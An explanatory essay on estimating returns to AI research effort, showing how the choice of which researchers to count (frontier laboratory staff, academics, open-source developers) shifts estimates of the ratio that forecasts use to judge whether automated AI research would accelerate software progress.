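# Which Researchers Count as Contributing to Frontier AI Algorithmic Progress

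## The research input series and why its boundary matters

Software progress in artificial intelligence is the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, due to better algorithms or better data. Much of the literature calls it algorithmic progress. To estimate how strongly research drives it, economists and forecasters usually divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. They estimate efficiency growth by comparing models. To estimate effort growth, they need a yearly measure of research, called the research input series, and must decide whose work to count in it.

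The boundary of the research input series determines which researchers count. A narrow boundary includes only those at frontier laboratories, organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A broad boundary also includes outside researchers, such as academics and open-source developers. The choice matters because the resulting ratio is used to forecast what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves.

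### Software progress and its speed

The usual example of a method that cuts training compute is the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The modern Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. They estimate that this change of design accounts for 72% (in logarithms) of the efficiency gains they measured at 2023 compute levels.

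The older estimate of the overall speed of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year, meaning that each year a developer needs about a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that developers could reach the same performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year.

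Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier frontier model with less compute. The median reduction in compute was about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and they considered the method quite unreliable. In February 2026, Ho wrote in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 study, that guess includes post-training, the further training a model gets after its first pass over a large body of text.

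The range is wide more because the data are poor than because researchers disagree. Laboratories often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend. The 2024 model also assumed that software quality was equal across all laboratories at any one date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this assumption could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. The assumption also leaves unclear whose progress the figure measures. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the progress attributed to clever algorithms, so "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

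### The Jones law of motion

To connect progress with effort, nearly everyone in this literature borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, software included. Up to a constant that sets the units, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) F^λ

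Here A is software efficiency. When A doubles, a given capability takes half the training compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. F is research input, the effective amount of research at time t. It may combine people with the computers they run experiments on.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the progress. If it is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the progress because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is zero, a constant research force would keep A growing by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage would fall each year unless research increased.

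Neither exponent is easy to measure alone, but their ratio is easier. Divide both sides by A, and the left-hand side becomes the growth rate of software efficiency, g_A:

g_A = A^(−β) F^λ

Take natural logarithms:

ln g_A = λ ln F − β ln A

Now differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of ln F is the growth rate of research input, g_F, and the derivative of ln A is g_A:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_F − β g_A

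In a steady state software efficiency grows at a constant rate, so the left-hand side is zero. That leaves λ g_F = β g_A, or

r = λ/β = g_A / g_F

The ratio r measures returns to research effort as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input quadruples efficiency.

The growth rates have to be natural-log rates, as in the derivation. Suppose efficiency triples each year, a log rate of ln 3, or 1.10, while research input grows by a factor of 2.3, a log rate of 0.83. Then r is about 1.3. Dividing the percentage growth rates instead, 200 by 130, would give 1.5, which is not the r of the equation. Raising the estimate of efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year, a log rate of 2.30, slightly more than doubles r for any given input series.

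Dividing one growth rate by another is attractive when data are scarce, and Erdil and colleagues accept this "naive method" for rough work, but they warn that it can mislead when λ is small. The method also requires a steady state, or something near one, and AI research hardly seems to have been in one since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Tadepalli concedes a further mismatch in his own calculation, which measures staff growth largely since late 2022 but uses a main efficiency figure covering April 2024 to November 2025.

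### Why the threshold is one

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software lets the same machines run more AI researchers, so research input (F) rises in proportion to software efficiency (A). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) both set out this case. Substituting F = kA into the equation, with k a constant, gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (r above 1), each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers it, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

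*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and they keep getting shorter, so that efficiency grows without limit within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

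Published estimates fall between and beyond those two. Tadepalli finds that their central values all lie between 0.8 and 4, on both sides of the threshold, and that their uncertainty ranges extend further in both directions. Small differences near the threshold have large consequences. Chan and colleagues take average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, which give an r of roughly 1.4, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. (A λ above 1 is odd because it implies that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, and other models in this literature rule it out.) They also caution that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on the efficiency of running models.

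All this treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also test ideas, which takes experiment compute, the computing power used for trials rather than final training runs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, write research input as a function of labour and experiment compute. They guess from the split of research budgets that a 1% rise in experiment compute raises research input by about 0.67%. If experiment compute stays fixed, a 1% rise in the number of automated researchers then raises research input by only about 0.33%. The relevant value becomes (1 − 0.67) × λ/β, and all their central estimates drop below 1.

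The penalty could be smaller or much larger. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can substitute for compute. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, they found the two to be good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Twenty-seven observations are too few to decide between these estimates, particularly as Whitfill and Wu had to assume a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add human labour and training compute to the possible bottlenecks.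 An r above 1 measured while compute was growing fast therefore does not guarantee acceleration once compute stops growing.

### Who could be on the list

Nobody observes F directly. Researchers who estimate it count staff, papers or paper authors, sometimes adding compute, and every count starts from a list of people whose work is assumed to have affected A. The equation doesn't specify who belongs on that list. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where the input could be the handful of people working on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. They add that in a young field the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base.

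Deciding which research to count is also a problem outside AI. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the 2020 study that made this kind of calculation famous. They gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. "We simply did not know how to construct a research series," they wrote. Erdil and colleagues report that choosing the list of researchers that best fits the data mostly fails, because often no input measure fits significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0). Anyone making these estimates therefore has to justify whom they count by arguing from what each group does.

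Any sensible list includes research staff at frontier laboratories, who develop the methods that go into the largest models and have the compute to test them at full size. Academics generally have far less compute, but they publish architectures, training methods and analyses that anyone can use. Open-source developers write and maintain the freely available models, libraries and training code that others build on.

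Chinese laboratories are harder to place. Whitfill and Wu put DeepSeek among their four leading laboratories, but it could also be considered a follower. Ho thinks distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may have helped it come close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months. Other companies behind the frontier also train models and employ researchers. Firms such as Surge AI, whose revenue Ho puts at over $1 billion, and Scale AI sell training data to developers. Headcounts of AI researchers may leave these firms out entirely, but their work should be counted in some form if better data drives as much of software progress as Ho believes.

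The simplest reason to count outside researchers is that laboratories use their ideas. Ho and Whitfill observe that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work. They also note that Transformers commonly use residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which owe much to computer vision. Economists call it a spillover when one organisation's research helps another that did not pay for it. A research input series that counts only laboratory staff omits this contribution.

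Ho and Whitfill mention an argument against counting researchers outside the major companies, which is that their ideas may be much less useful because it is unclear whether those ideas work at the compute scale of frontier models. The Transformer results above partly support this, since a method's value can change a great deal with scale. The number of researchers is also a problem. Eth and Davidson guess that hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, and that the vast majority are not trying to improve the most capable systems. If each of them counted as much as a frontier researcher, most of the series would be work that had little to do with A.

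A group can contribute a great deal to software progress without changing the measured growth of input. Suppose academics supplied half of all useful research in 2015 and still supply half today. Software would have advanced far more slowly without them, but adding them to a series that had left them out would double F in every year without changing its growth rate. The constant in the Jones equation would change to offset the doubling, and r would stay the same. Chan and colleagues say that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r unless labour in those fields grows at the same rate as labour inside the boundary. On Tadepalli's figures, the rates differ widely, with staff at frontier laboratories growing about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 and research and engineering staff across the whole sector growing by about 23%.

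## How adding a group changes the measured growth rate

Two groups of researchers can grow at very different speeds without the difference mattering much to r, if one of them supplies nearly all the research. What matters is each group's share of the total. Suppose that N_1 people work at frontier laboratories and N_2 people do AI research elsewhere. An estimator who wants to count both needs a spillover weight, w, a number usually between 0 and 1 for how much a unit of outside research adds to what a laboratory can use. Total research input is then

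F = N_1 + w N_2

A weight of 0 gives the narrow boundary, and a weight of 1 counts everyone equally. If the two groups grow at rates g_1 and g_2, the total rises by

dF/dt = g_1 N_1 + g_2 w N_2

Divide by F, and write s for the frontier share of input, N_1/F:

g_F = s g_1 + (1 − s) g_2

For any number of groups, total input grows at the average of the groups' growth rates, weighted by their shares of input.

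If g_1 and g_2 are equal, s drops out of the formula, so adding a group that grows at the same rate as the rest leaves r unchanged, however large the group is. Adding it multiplies the series by a constant c, and since ln(cF) = ln c + ln F, the growth rate stays the same.

If the two groups grow at different rates, r lies between its value for the fast group alone and its value for the slow group alone, depending on the groups' shares. Those shares depend on each group's headcount multiplied by its weight, so counting 100,000 outsiders at a weight of 0.05 is the same as counting 5,000 at full weight. A percentage error in the number of outsiders therefore affects r as much as the same percentage error in their weight.

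### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up, including the weight. Estimating a real weight is a separate problem. The example has 1,000 frontier researchers, whose number grows 2.3-fold a year, and 100,000 outside researchers, whose number grows 20% a year. Software efficiency triples each year, a natural-log rate of 1.0986.

| Step | Frontier staff only | Everyone counted equally | Outsiders weighted at 0.05 |
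|---|---|---|---|
| Input at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 + 100,000 = 101,000 | 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 |
| Input a year later | 2,300 | 2,300 + 120,000 = 122,300 | 2,300 + 6,000 = 8,300 |
| Growth over the year | 2.30-fold | 1.21-fold | 1.38-fold |
| Natural log of that growth | 0.8329 | 0.1914 | 0.3245 |
| r (1.0986 divided by the log) | 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

Software progress is the same in all three columns. When everyone counts equally, frontier staff are 1% of the total, so their rapid growth barely affects the total's growth rate. When outsiders are weighted at 0.05, frontier staff are a sixth of the total, and r is about midway between its values in the other two columns. That middle value depends on guesses about the number of outsiders and their weight. It would be 2.6 with half as many outsiders or half the weight, and 4.2 with twice as many outsiders.

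Every value of r in the table is above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, but this depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. If it only doubled, r would be 0.83 counting frontier staff alone and 2.1 using the weighted count, so whether progress is forecast to accelerate would depend on which of the two counts is used.

The formula above holds at a single instant, but the table covers a whole year, so the arithmetic is slightly different. The growth factor for the year is the average of the groups' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start, so one-sixth of 2.3 plus five-sixths of 1.2 gives 1.38. INSEE's *Contribution to GDP growth (national accounts)*, a definition from France's statistics office, applies this method to the parts of national output. In simple cases, a component's contribution to growth is its growth rate times its share of the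 total in the previous period. Averaging the logarithms with the starting shares would give 0.29 instead of 0.32, and an r of 3.8. The results differ because the frontier share rises from a sixth to 28% over the year.

Published uncertainty ranges may not cover differences this large. Tadepalli's simulations let research input grow between about 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year, a range that reflects uncertainty about how fast frontier staff have grown. In the example, changing which researchers count lowers input growth to 1.4-fold or 1.2-fold, well below that range. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the exact rate of input growth would remove only 11% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. The 11% is therefore a fair measure of how much input growth matters if it is already settled which researchers count, but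 it is probably too low if that is still uncertain.

### Composition drift

Suppose both groups in the weighted case keep growing at the same speeds for five more years.

| Years from start | Frontier staff | Outsiders after weighting | Frontier share | Growth over the next year | r from that year alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% | 1.38-fold | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2,300 | 6,000 | 28% | 1.50-fold | 2.7 |
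| 2 | 5,290 | 7,200 | 42% | 1.67-fold | 2.2 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 8,640 | 58% | 1.84-fold | 1.8 |
| 4 | 27,984 | 10,368 | 73% | 2.00-fold | 1.6 |
| 5 | 64,363 | 12,442 | 84% | 2.12-fold | 1.5 |

Each group grows at a constant rate, but the total's growth rises from about 1.4-fold to about 2.1-fold a year because the faster-growing group makes up an increasing share of it. Software still triples every year, so r seems to fall by more than half. Only the mix of researchers has changed, but an analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

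Demographers know this effect well. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) shows that the change in a population's growth rate is the average change in its groups' growth rates plus the variance of those rates. The variance is positive whenever the rates differ, so the world's population growth rate would rise even if each country's rate stayed constant. Overall growth can even speed up while growth within the groups slows. Around the start of 1979, countries' growth rates were falling on average, but the world's rate was rising slightly because fast-growing countries were becoming a larger share of its population.

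In the research example, the variance is s(1 − s) times the squared gap between the two log growth rates. It is largest when the groups supply equal amounts of research, which happens after about two and a half years. Counting all the outsiders at full weight only delays this until about year seven. A narrow series can also drift if one frontier laboratory hires much faster than the others.

Dividing growth rates requires steady growth, and drift breaks that condition. If frontier staff and outsiders each grow steadily but at different rates, no weighted sum of the two can grow steadily. At most one of the boundaries in the first table could meet the condition with everyone counted, so anyone who divides growth rates for both a narrow and a broad series is making two incompatible assumptions.

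Constant growth matters because r is defined in terms of doublings of cumulative research, which is all the research done up to a given date. If yearly research input has grown at a constant rate for a long time, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so the growth rate of yearly input can be used instead. When the growth rate of yearly input is rising, cumulative research grows more slowly than yearly input does.

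In the example, yearly input rises 12.8-fold over the five years. If both groups had always grown at their present speeds, cumulative input would rise only 5.1-fold. Dividing five years of software growth by the growth of yearly input gives an r of 2.2, while dividing it by the growth of cumulative input gives 3.4. The match between 3.4 and the first-year figure is a coincidence. The second calculation also assumes that λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1.

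Erdil and colleagues give a general version of this correction that raises each moment's input to the power λ before summing. They also show that the simple ratio works well even when growth isn't constant, as long as input keeps rising and λ is large enough, because software progress then adjusts quickly to changes in research.

The correction also implies that software progress accelerated. With an r of 3.4 and this input series, software would have improved about 2.1-fold in the first year and 5-fold in the fifth, rather than tripling every year. Unlike a steadily growing narrow series, a broad series with a rapidly growing core predicts acceleration, so the record of software progress could in principle help to choose between boundaries. But the estimates of software progress are far too rough for that test.

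All this drift comes from adding the groups together, which treats them as substitutes. At a weight of 0.05, twenty outsiders can always replace one frontier researcher. Tadepalli objects to this assumption in the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would eventually do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If the two kinds of research instead multiply each other, so that input is frontier staff to the power one-sixth times outsiders to the power five-sixths, the fixed exponents replace the changing shares and growth stays at about 1.34-fold a year indefinitely. If the two were even harder to substitute, the slower-growing group would hold back the total and growth would fall over time. Researchers usually add headcounts mostly because it is easy, and nobody has established which of these models is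 closest to AI research.

### Laboratories that join and researchers who move

Membership in each group, treated as fixed so far, changes when laboratories reach the frontier or fall behind it and when researchers change jobs.

When a company first counts as a frontier laboratory, its entire staff enters a narrow series at once. Suppose that in the first year of the example, a company with 500 researchers trains its first frontier model. The narrow series ends the year at 2,800 instead of 2,300, so growth is 2.8-fold and r drops from 1.3 to 1.07. Most of those 500 people were doing the same work the year before. A series that counts everyone equally already included them, so r doesn't change. In a series that gives researchers outside frontier laboratories a weight of 0.05, they go from counting as 25 researchers to 500, and r falls from 3.4 to 2.9.

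Three of the four laboratories studied by Whitfill and Wu were founded during the period their data cover, 2014 to 2024. OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023, so only DeepMind existed throughout. Their paper estimates how well labour substitutes for compute, which doesn't require a total headcount, so this isn't an error. But anyone who summed the four laboratories into an input series would have to decide how to handle the years in which the newer three appear.

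One remedy is to count a newcomer's staff in earlier years too. If the company in the example had 400 researchers at the start of the year, the narrow series would double from 1,400 to 2,800, and r would be 1.6. The narrow boundary therefore gives an r of 1.07, 1.3 or 1.6, depending on how the estimator treats a single company. Counting backwards also introduces a bias, because today's leading laboratories are the ones that succeeded, and they probably grew faster than those that dropped out. Some of the jump may also be real, since a new laboratory can recruit people who weren't doing AI research before, and a method that smooths away every arrival would miss that growth.

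Researchers who change jobs cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. When someone leaves a university for a frontier laboratory, a narrow series rises by one, but a broad series with equal weights doesn't change because the person is still doing research. Suppose that 500 of the 1,300 people the laboratories added in the first year came from universities. If they had stayed at their universities, frontier staff would have grown 1.8-fold instead of 2.3-fold, and the narrow r would have been 1.9 instead of 1.3. With everyone counted equally, r would be 5.7 in either case. Those 500 people equal half of the original frontier workforce but only 0.5% of the outsiders, so their move changes the frontier count by a much larger proportion than the outsider count.

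Whether the rise in the narrow series is an error depends on how the move changes the researcher's work. Someone who gains access to far more experiment compute, and can test ideas at full size, may well contribute more than before. The equal-weight series misses that gain entirely, while a series with a weight of 0.05 counts each researcher twenty times as much from the day they change employer.

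The people laboratories hire were probably more useful to frontier research before they moved than the weight implies. The weight is an average over all outsiders, including many whose work has nothing to do with frontier models, and laboratories presumably recruit people whose research they already find useful. If each of the 500 had contributed half as much as a frontier researcher while still at a university, their move would add 250 to usable research, but the weighted series would record 475, making its growth too high and its r too low. A better series would give different outsiders different weights, which requires knowing much more about them than their number.

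When hiring is fast, even the narrow count may overstate how quickly research input grows. Erdil and colleagues note, in discussing research spending, that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. When staff grow 2.3-fold in a year, more than half of those there at the end of the year joined during it. If these new staff contribute less than their colleagues, research input has grown more slowly than the headcount, and r is higher than the headcount suggests.

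### When a broader boundary lowers r

Including the outsiders in the example always raises r because they grow slowly. Adding a group that grows faster than the series it joins lowers r, and Chan and colleagues accordingly warn that imperfect measures of research labour could bias estimates of r in either direction.

Young companies just behind the frontier could be a fast-growing group. Suppose they have 200 people, that this number quadruples each year, and that their work counts in full. Adding them to the 1,000 frontier staff raises input growth from 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold and lowers r from 1.3 to 1.2. The effect is small at first because the group is small, but its share would rise quickly at that growth rate. Any new group can grow fast from a low base, whether at the frontier or behind it, so groups outside the frontier don't necessarily grow slowly. An estimator who adds both slow-growing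 academics and fast-growing companies could find that r hardly changes because two large corrections cancel out.

The direction of the effect can also reverse from one period to the next. Suppose the frontier laboratories in the example cut their hiring so that staff grow by only 10% a year, while outsiders continue to grow by 20%. Adding outsiders at a weight of 0.05 would now lower r, from 11.5 to 6.5. Neither value is a credible measure of returns to research, because software might keep tripling each year for a while as a result of earlier research, and r would divide that growth by the workforce's current, slower growth.

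## Boundaries drawn in published estimates

Estimators have mostly counted whichever researchers the available data cover. The main published values of r rely on either a database of papers, which covers everyone who publishes in a field, or a company's staff numbers, which cover one laboratory. These estimates count each group of researchers either fully or not at all.

### Everyone who publishes in a field

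The most widely used value, an r of about 1.4, comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors across papers that OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, labels with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". They measured output using a 2022 estimate by two of them that the efficiency of training vision models doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They repeated the analysis for three other kinds of software: reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) and linear programming (a method of optimisation).

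| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors a year | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.9-fold | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6-fold | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

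The growth in authors is calculated from the simple ratio of growth rates that the survey reports beside each full estimate. For vision, that ratio is 1.45. Doubling every nine months is a log growth rate of 0.92 a year, and dividing that by 1.45 gives a log growth rate of about 0.64 a year for the number of authors.

Growth of 1.9-fold a year for ten years multiplies the number of authors about 600 times, and recruitment alone can hardly explain that. Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012, and people who had worked on vision for years would have entered the count only when they took up the new methods. The same problem arises when a company reaches the frontier and its whole staff enters the series at once. Counting everyone in computer vision would probably have shown much slower growth, and so a higher r.

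The vision count includes university and company researchers who publish. Each author counts once, regardless of contribution. The count omits people who invented useful methods in other fields. It also omits compute, although the computers available to vision researchers improved enormously over the decade.

SAT solvers and linear programming show how much r depends on the rate of software improvement. The number of authors grew at almost the same rate in both fields, but r is more than three times as high for SAT solvers because the software improved about three times as fast. Even that rate of improvement is a rough estimate, which combines a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance.

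The intervals in the table come from Bayesian inference. In the survey, Erdil and colleagues start from a prior distribution that puts r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, then update only on the average growth rate of efficiency in each field. The intervals therefore cover uncertainty about r only on the assumption that the author count is the right input. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of input, and that they had too little data to make it in a more principled way.

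The estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, used far better data and didn't count people. Its input was the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes to the program. Between 2013 and 2024, testing grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, and dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 2.4. The full statistical model, fitted to 255 observations, gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Both calculations use the same boundary, so the estimation method alone changes r almost threefold.

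Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the other fields because Stockfish has the best data. Stockfish is also one of the few cases where the input had a statistically detectable effect on progress (p = 0.004). But counting only Stockfish tests as the input draws an extremely narrow boundary. The count leaves out all of other people's research on neural networks, even though Stockfish's largest jump in efficiency came in 2020, when its developers adopted a small neural network to judge positions.

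### How the vision estimate entered forecasts

Eth and Davidson of Forethought used the vision estimate as their main evidence that r is above 1, and added a check with a much broader boundary. They measured output with a study of algorithms of all kinds, in which the median improvement on very large problems was 28% a year. They measured input with American employment in computer programming, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and American bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science, which rose about 25-fold and 20-fold. They summarised all three input series as growth of roughly 7% a year and divided 28 by 7 to get an r of about 4. With natural-log rates, the three series give r values of 4.4, 3.4 and 3.6.

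Few of those programmers were inventing algorithms, and the series omits everyone inventing them outside the United States. Eth and Davidson recommend "an especially large grain of salt". Dividing the threefold annual progress of language models by the same 7% growth would give an r of about 16, which is hard to believe. The check gives a reasonable-looking answer only because it compares a broad, slow-growing count of programmers with a similarly broad and slow measure of progress.

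They guess that hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research, and they use this figure to compare today's workforce with a future automated one, but not in these calculations.

Based on this evidence, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. To get this range, they raise the efficiency-based estimates by up to a factor of two for post-training and other improvements that multiply the gains from training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities. With hardware held constant, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

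The successor to that work, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), sets out such adjustments one by one. It starts with the vision value of r, 1.4, and doubles it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI systems more capable, which is worth more than running extra copies of them. It then raises r to 4 to include post-training, and lowers it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing. Replacing the nine-month doubling time with the 16-month one that OpenAI measured at a fixed level of capability reduces r to 1.7. Finally, it lowers r to a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, because returns worsen as software nears its limits.

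Those steps all concern the output, the compute or the future. The researchers counted are still the people who wrote vision papers up to 2022. If a better boundary had shown the number of researchers growing at half the log rate, the starting value would have been 2.9, and the same proportional adjustments would have ended near 2.4. That is within the published range, but it would make accelerating progress look considerably more likely.

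### Two boundaries for language models

Language models matter more than image recognition for these forecasts, and Ho and Whitfill are unusual in trying two boundaries for them. Their first input series is the number of papers that OpenAlex labels with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". It resembles the vision series but counts papers, whereas the earlier survey counted authors. They prefer papers because productive researchers publish more. But if the average researcher's output rises over time, the number of papers grows faster than the number of researchers, which lowers the estimate of r.

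Counting papers gives a central estimate of r for language models that is above 1 and higher than the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. It must be below about 3, because dividing it by three to account for fixed compute brings it under 1. The credible intervals for the three fields overlap a good deal, so the higher estimate is weak evidence that returns are better for language models.

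A count of language-processing papers still leaves out useful work in computer vision, such as the work on residual connections. Adding vision papers would include that work, but also many papers irrelevant to language models. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research at companies, where much of the work is training models.

For the second series they went to the opposite extreme and counted a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. The input combines staff and compute. Write g_L for the log growth rate of staff, g_K for that of compute, and ε for the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%. If staff account for the remainder, then

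r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

OpenAI's staff grew at a log rate of about 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold, and its spending on compute at about 1.3, or 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill set ε at 0.67 and software growth at 1.1, which is threefold a year. That gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The narrow boundary therefore puts r just below 1, and the broad one puts it clearly above 1. But the two calculations also differ in method. The broad one includes compute, covers only the years since ChatGPT, and divides growth rates, whereas the narrow one uses Bayesian inference, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary.

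The value of ε, 0.67, is the average of two estimates of compute's share of research spending, both based on OpenAI's accounts. In a competitive market, this share should equal compute's contribution at the margin. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the estimate counts only research staff, including the stock they receive as pay, and uses a broader measure of research spending. The choice of share hardly affects r, which is 0.99 at 59% and 0.93 at 75%.

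The choice of share matters much more if compute stops growing, because r must then be multiplied by 1 − ε, which gives 0.40 at the lower share and 0.23 at the higher one. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an ε of only about 0.22. With that value, the OpenAI figures give an r of 1.16, or 0.90 with compute fixed. Both are closer to 1 than most of the other estimates, which makes it harder to draw a clear conclusion.

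A more awkward problem is that the input series covers only OpenAI, while the threefold figure describes progress in language models in general, not all of which came from OpenAI's staff. The dates don't match well either, since the older estimate of threefold progress uses models released up to 2023, and the input series starts just before that.

Ho and Whitfill argue that including academia would probably raise r, because they expect both researchers and compute to have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Their evidence is indirect: private companies own a rising share of large computing clusters, and academics produce a falling share of notable models. They don't make the correction because nobody knows how much compute academics used for research each year. They also caution that outside ideas may be less useful if they fail at frontier scale.

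The size of the correction depends on how much academia contributes. Suppose outside research, including both staff and compute, grows by 23% a year, the rate Tadepalli reports for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. The unadjusted result then reverses, with r rising above 1, if outsiders supply a little over 5% of all usable research. After the adjustment for fixed compute, r exceeds 1 only if they supply more than 80%.

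Counting more people without counting their compute would change r much less than counting both. Compute has two-thirds of the weight, so if OpenAI's compute is used as a proxy for everyone's, r would be only 1.26 even if the workforce didn't grow at all. The missing data series on academic compute is therefore a bigger gap than the missing headcount.

### Other estimates based on laboratories

Another way to change the input is to continue counting only laboratory employees but discount the growth in their numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that the number of employees working on language model capabilities has roughly tripled each year. He thinks their average quality has fallen, so he counts this as a doubling. He then raises 2 to the power 0.7 to allow for duplicated effort, which gives 1.6-fold annual growth in effective labour. He also assumes fourfold growth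 in compute, with a weight of 0.4, and software progress of three to four times a year.

Greenblatt's first calculation from these numbers contained an error, and he accepted a correction. In the corrected version, research input grows at 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84. Software that improves 3.5-fold a year grows at ln 3.5, or 1.25, so r is 1.25 / 0.84, or 1.5. Holding compute fixed multiplies r by 0.6, which gives 0.9, or almost exactly 1 if software improves fourfold a year.

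Using the raw headcount instead of the discounted figure would lower r from 1.5 to 1.03, even though both figures cover the same people. Part of this difference comes from how research input is defined. The allowance for duplicated effort is normally included in λ, the exponent on research input, but Greenblatt applies it to the input, so his 1.5 isn't directly comparable with values that use plain headcounts.

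A co-author of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later estimated r for OpenAI. The estimate starts in January 2023 because the growth of OpenAI's workforce changed around the release of ChatGPT. Each year, total headcount grew 2.3-fold, experiment compute grew 3.7-fold, and software improved about tenfold. If labour is the only input, r is ln 10 / ln 2.3, or 2.76, and if compute is the only input, it is ln 10 / ln 3.7, or 1.76. Any mixture of the two gives a value in between.

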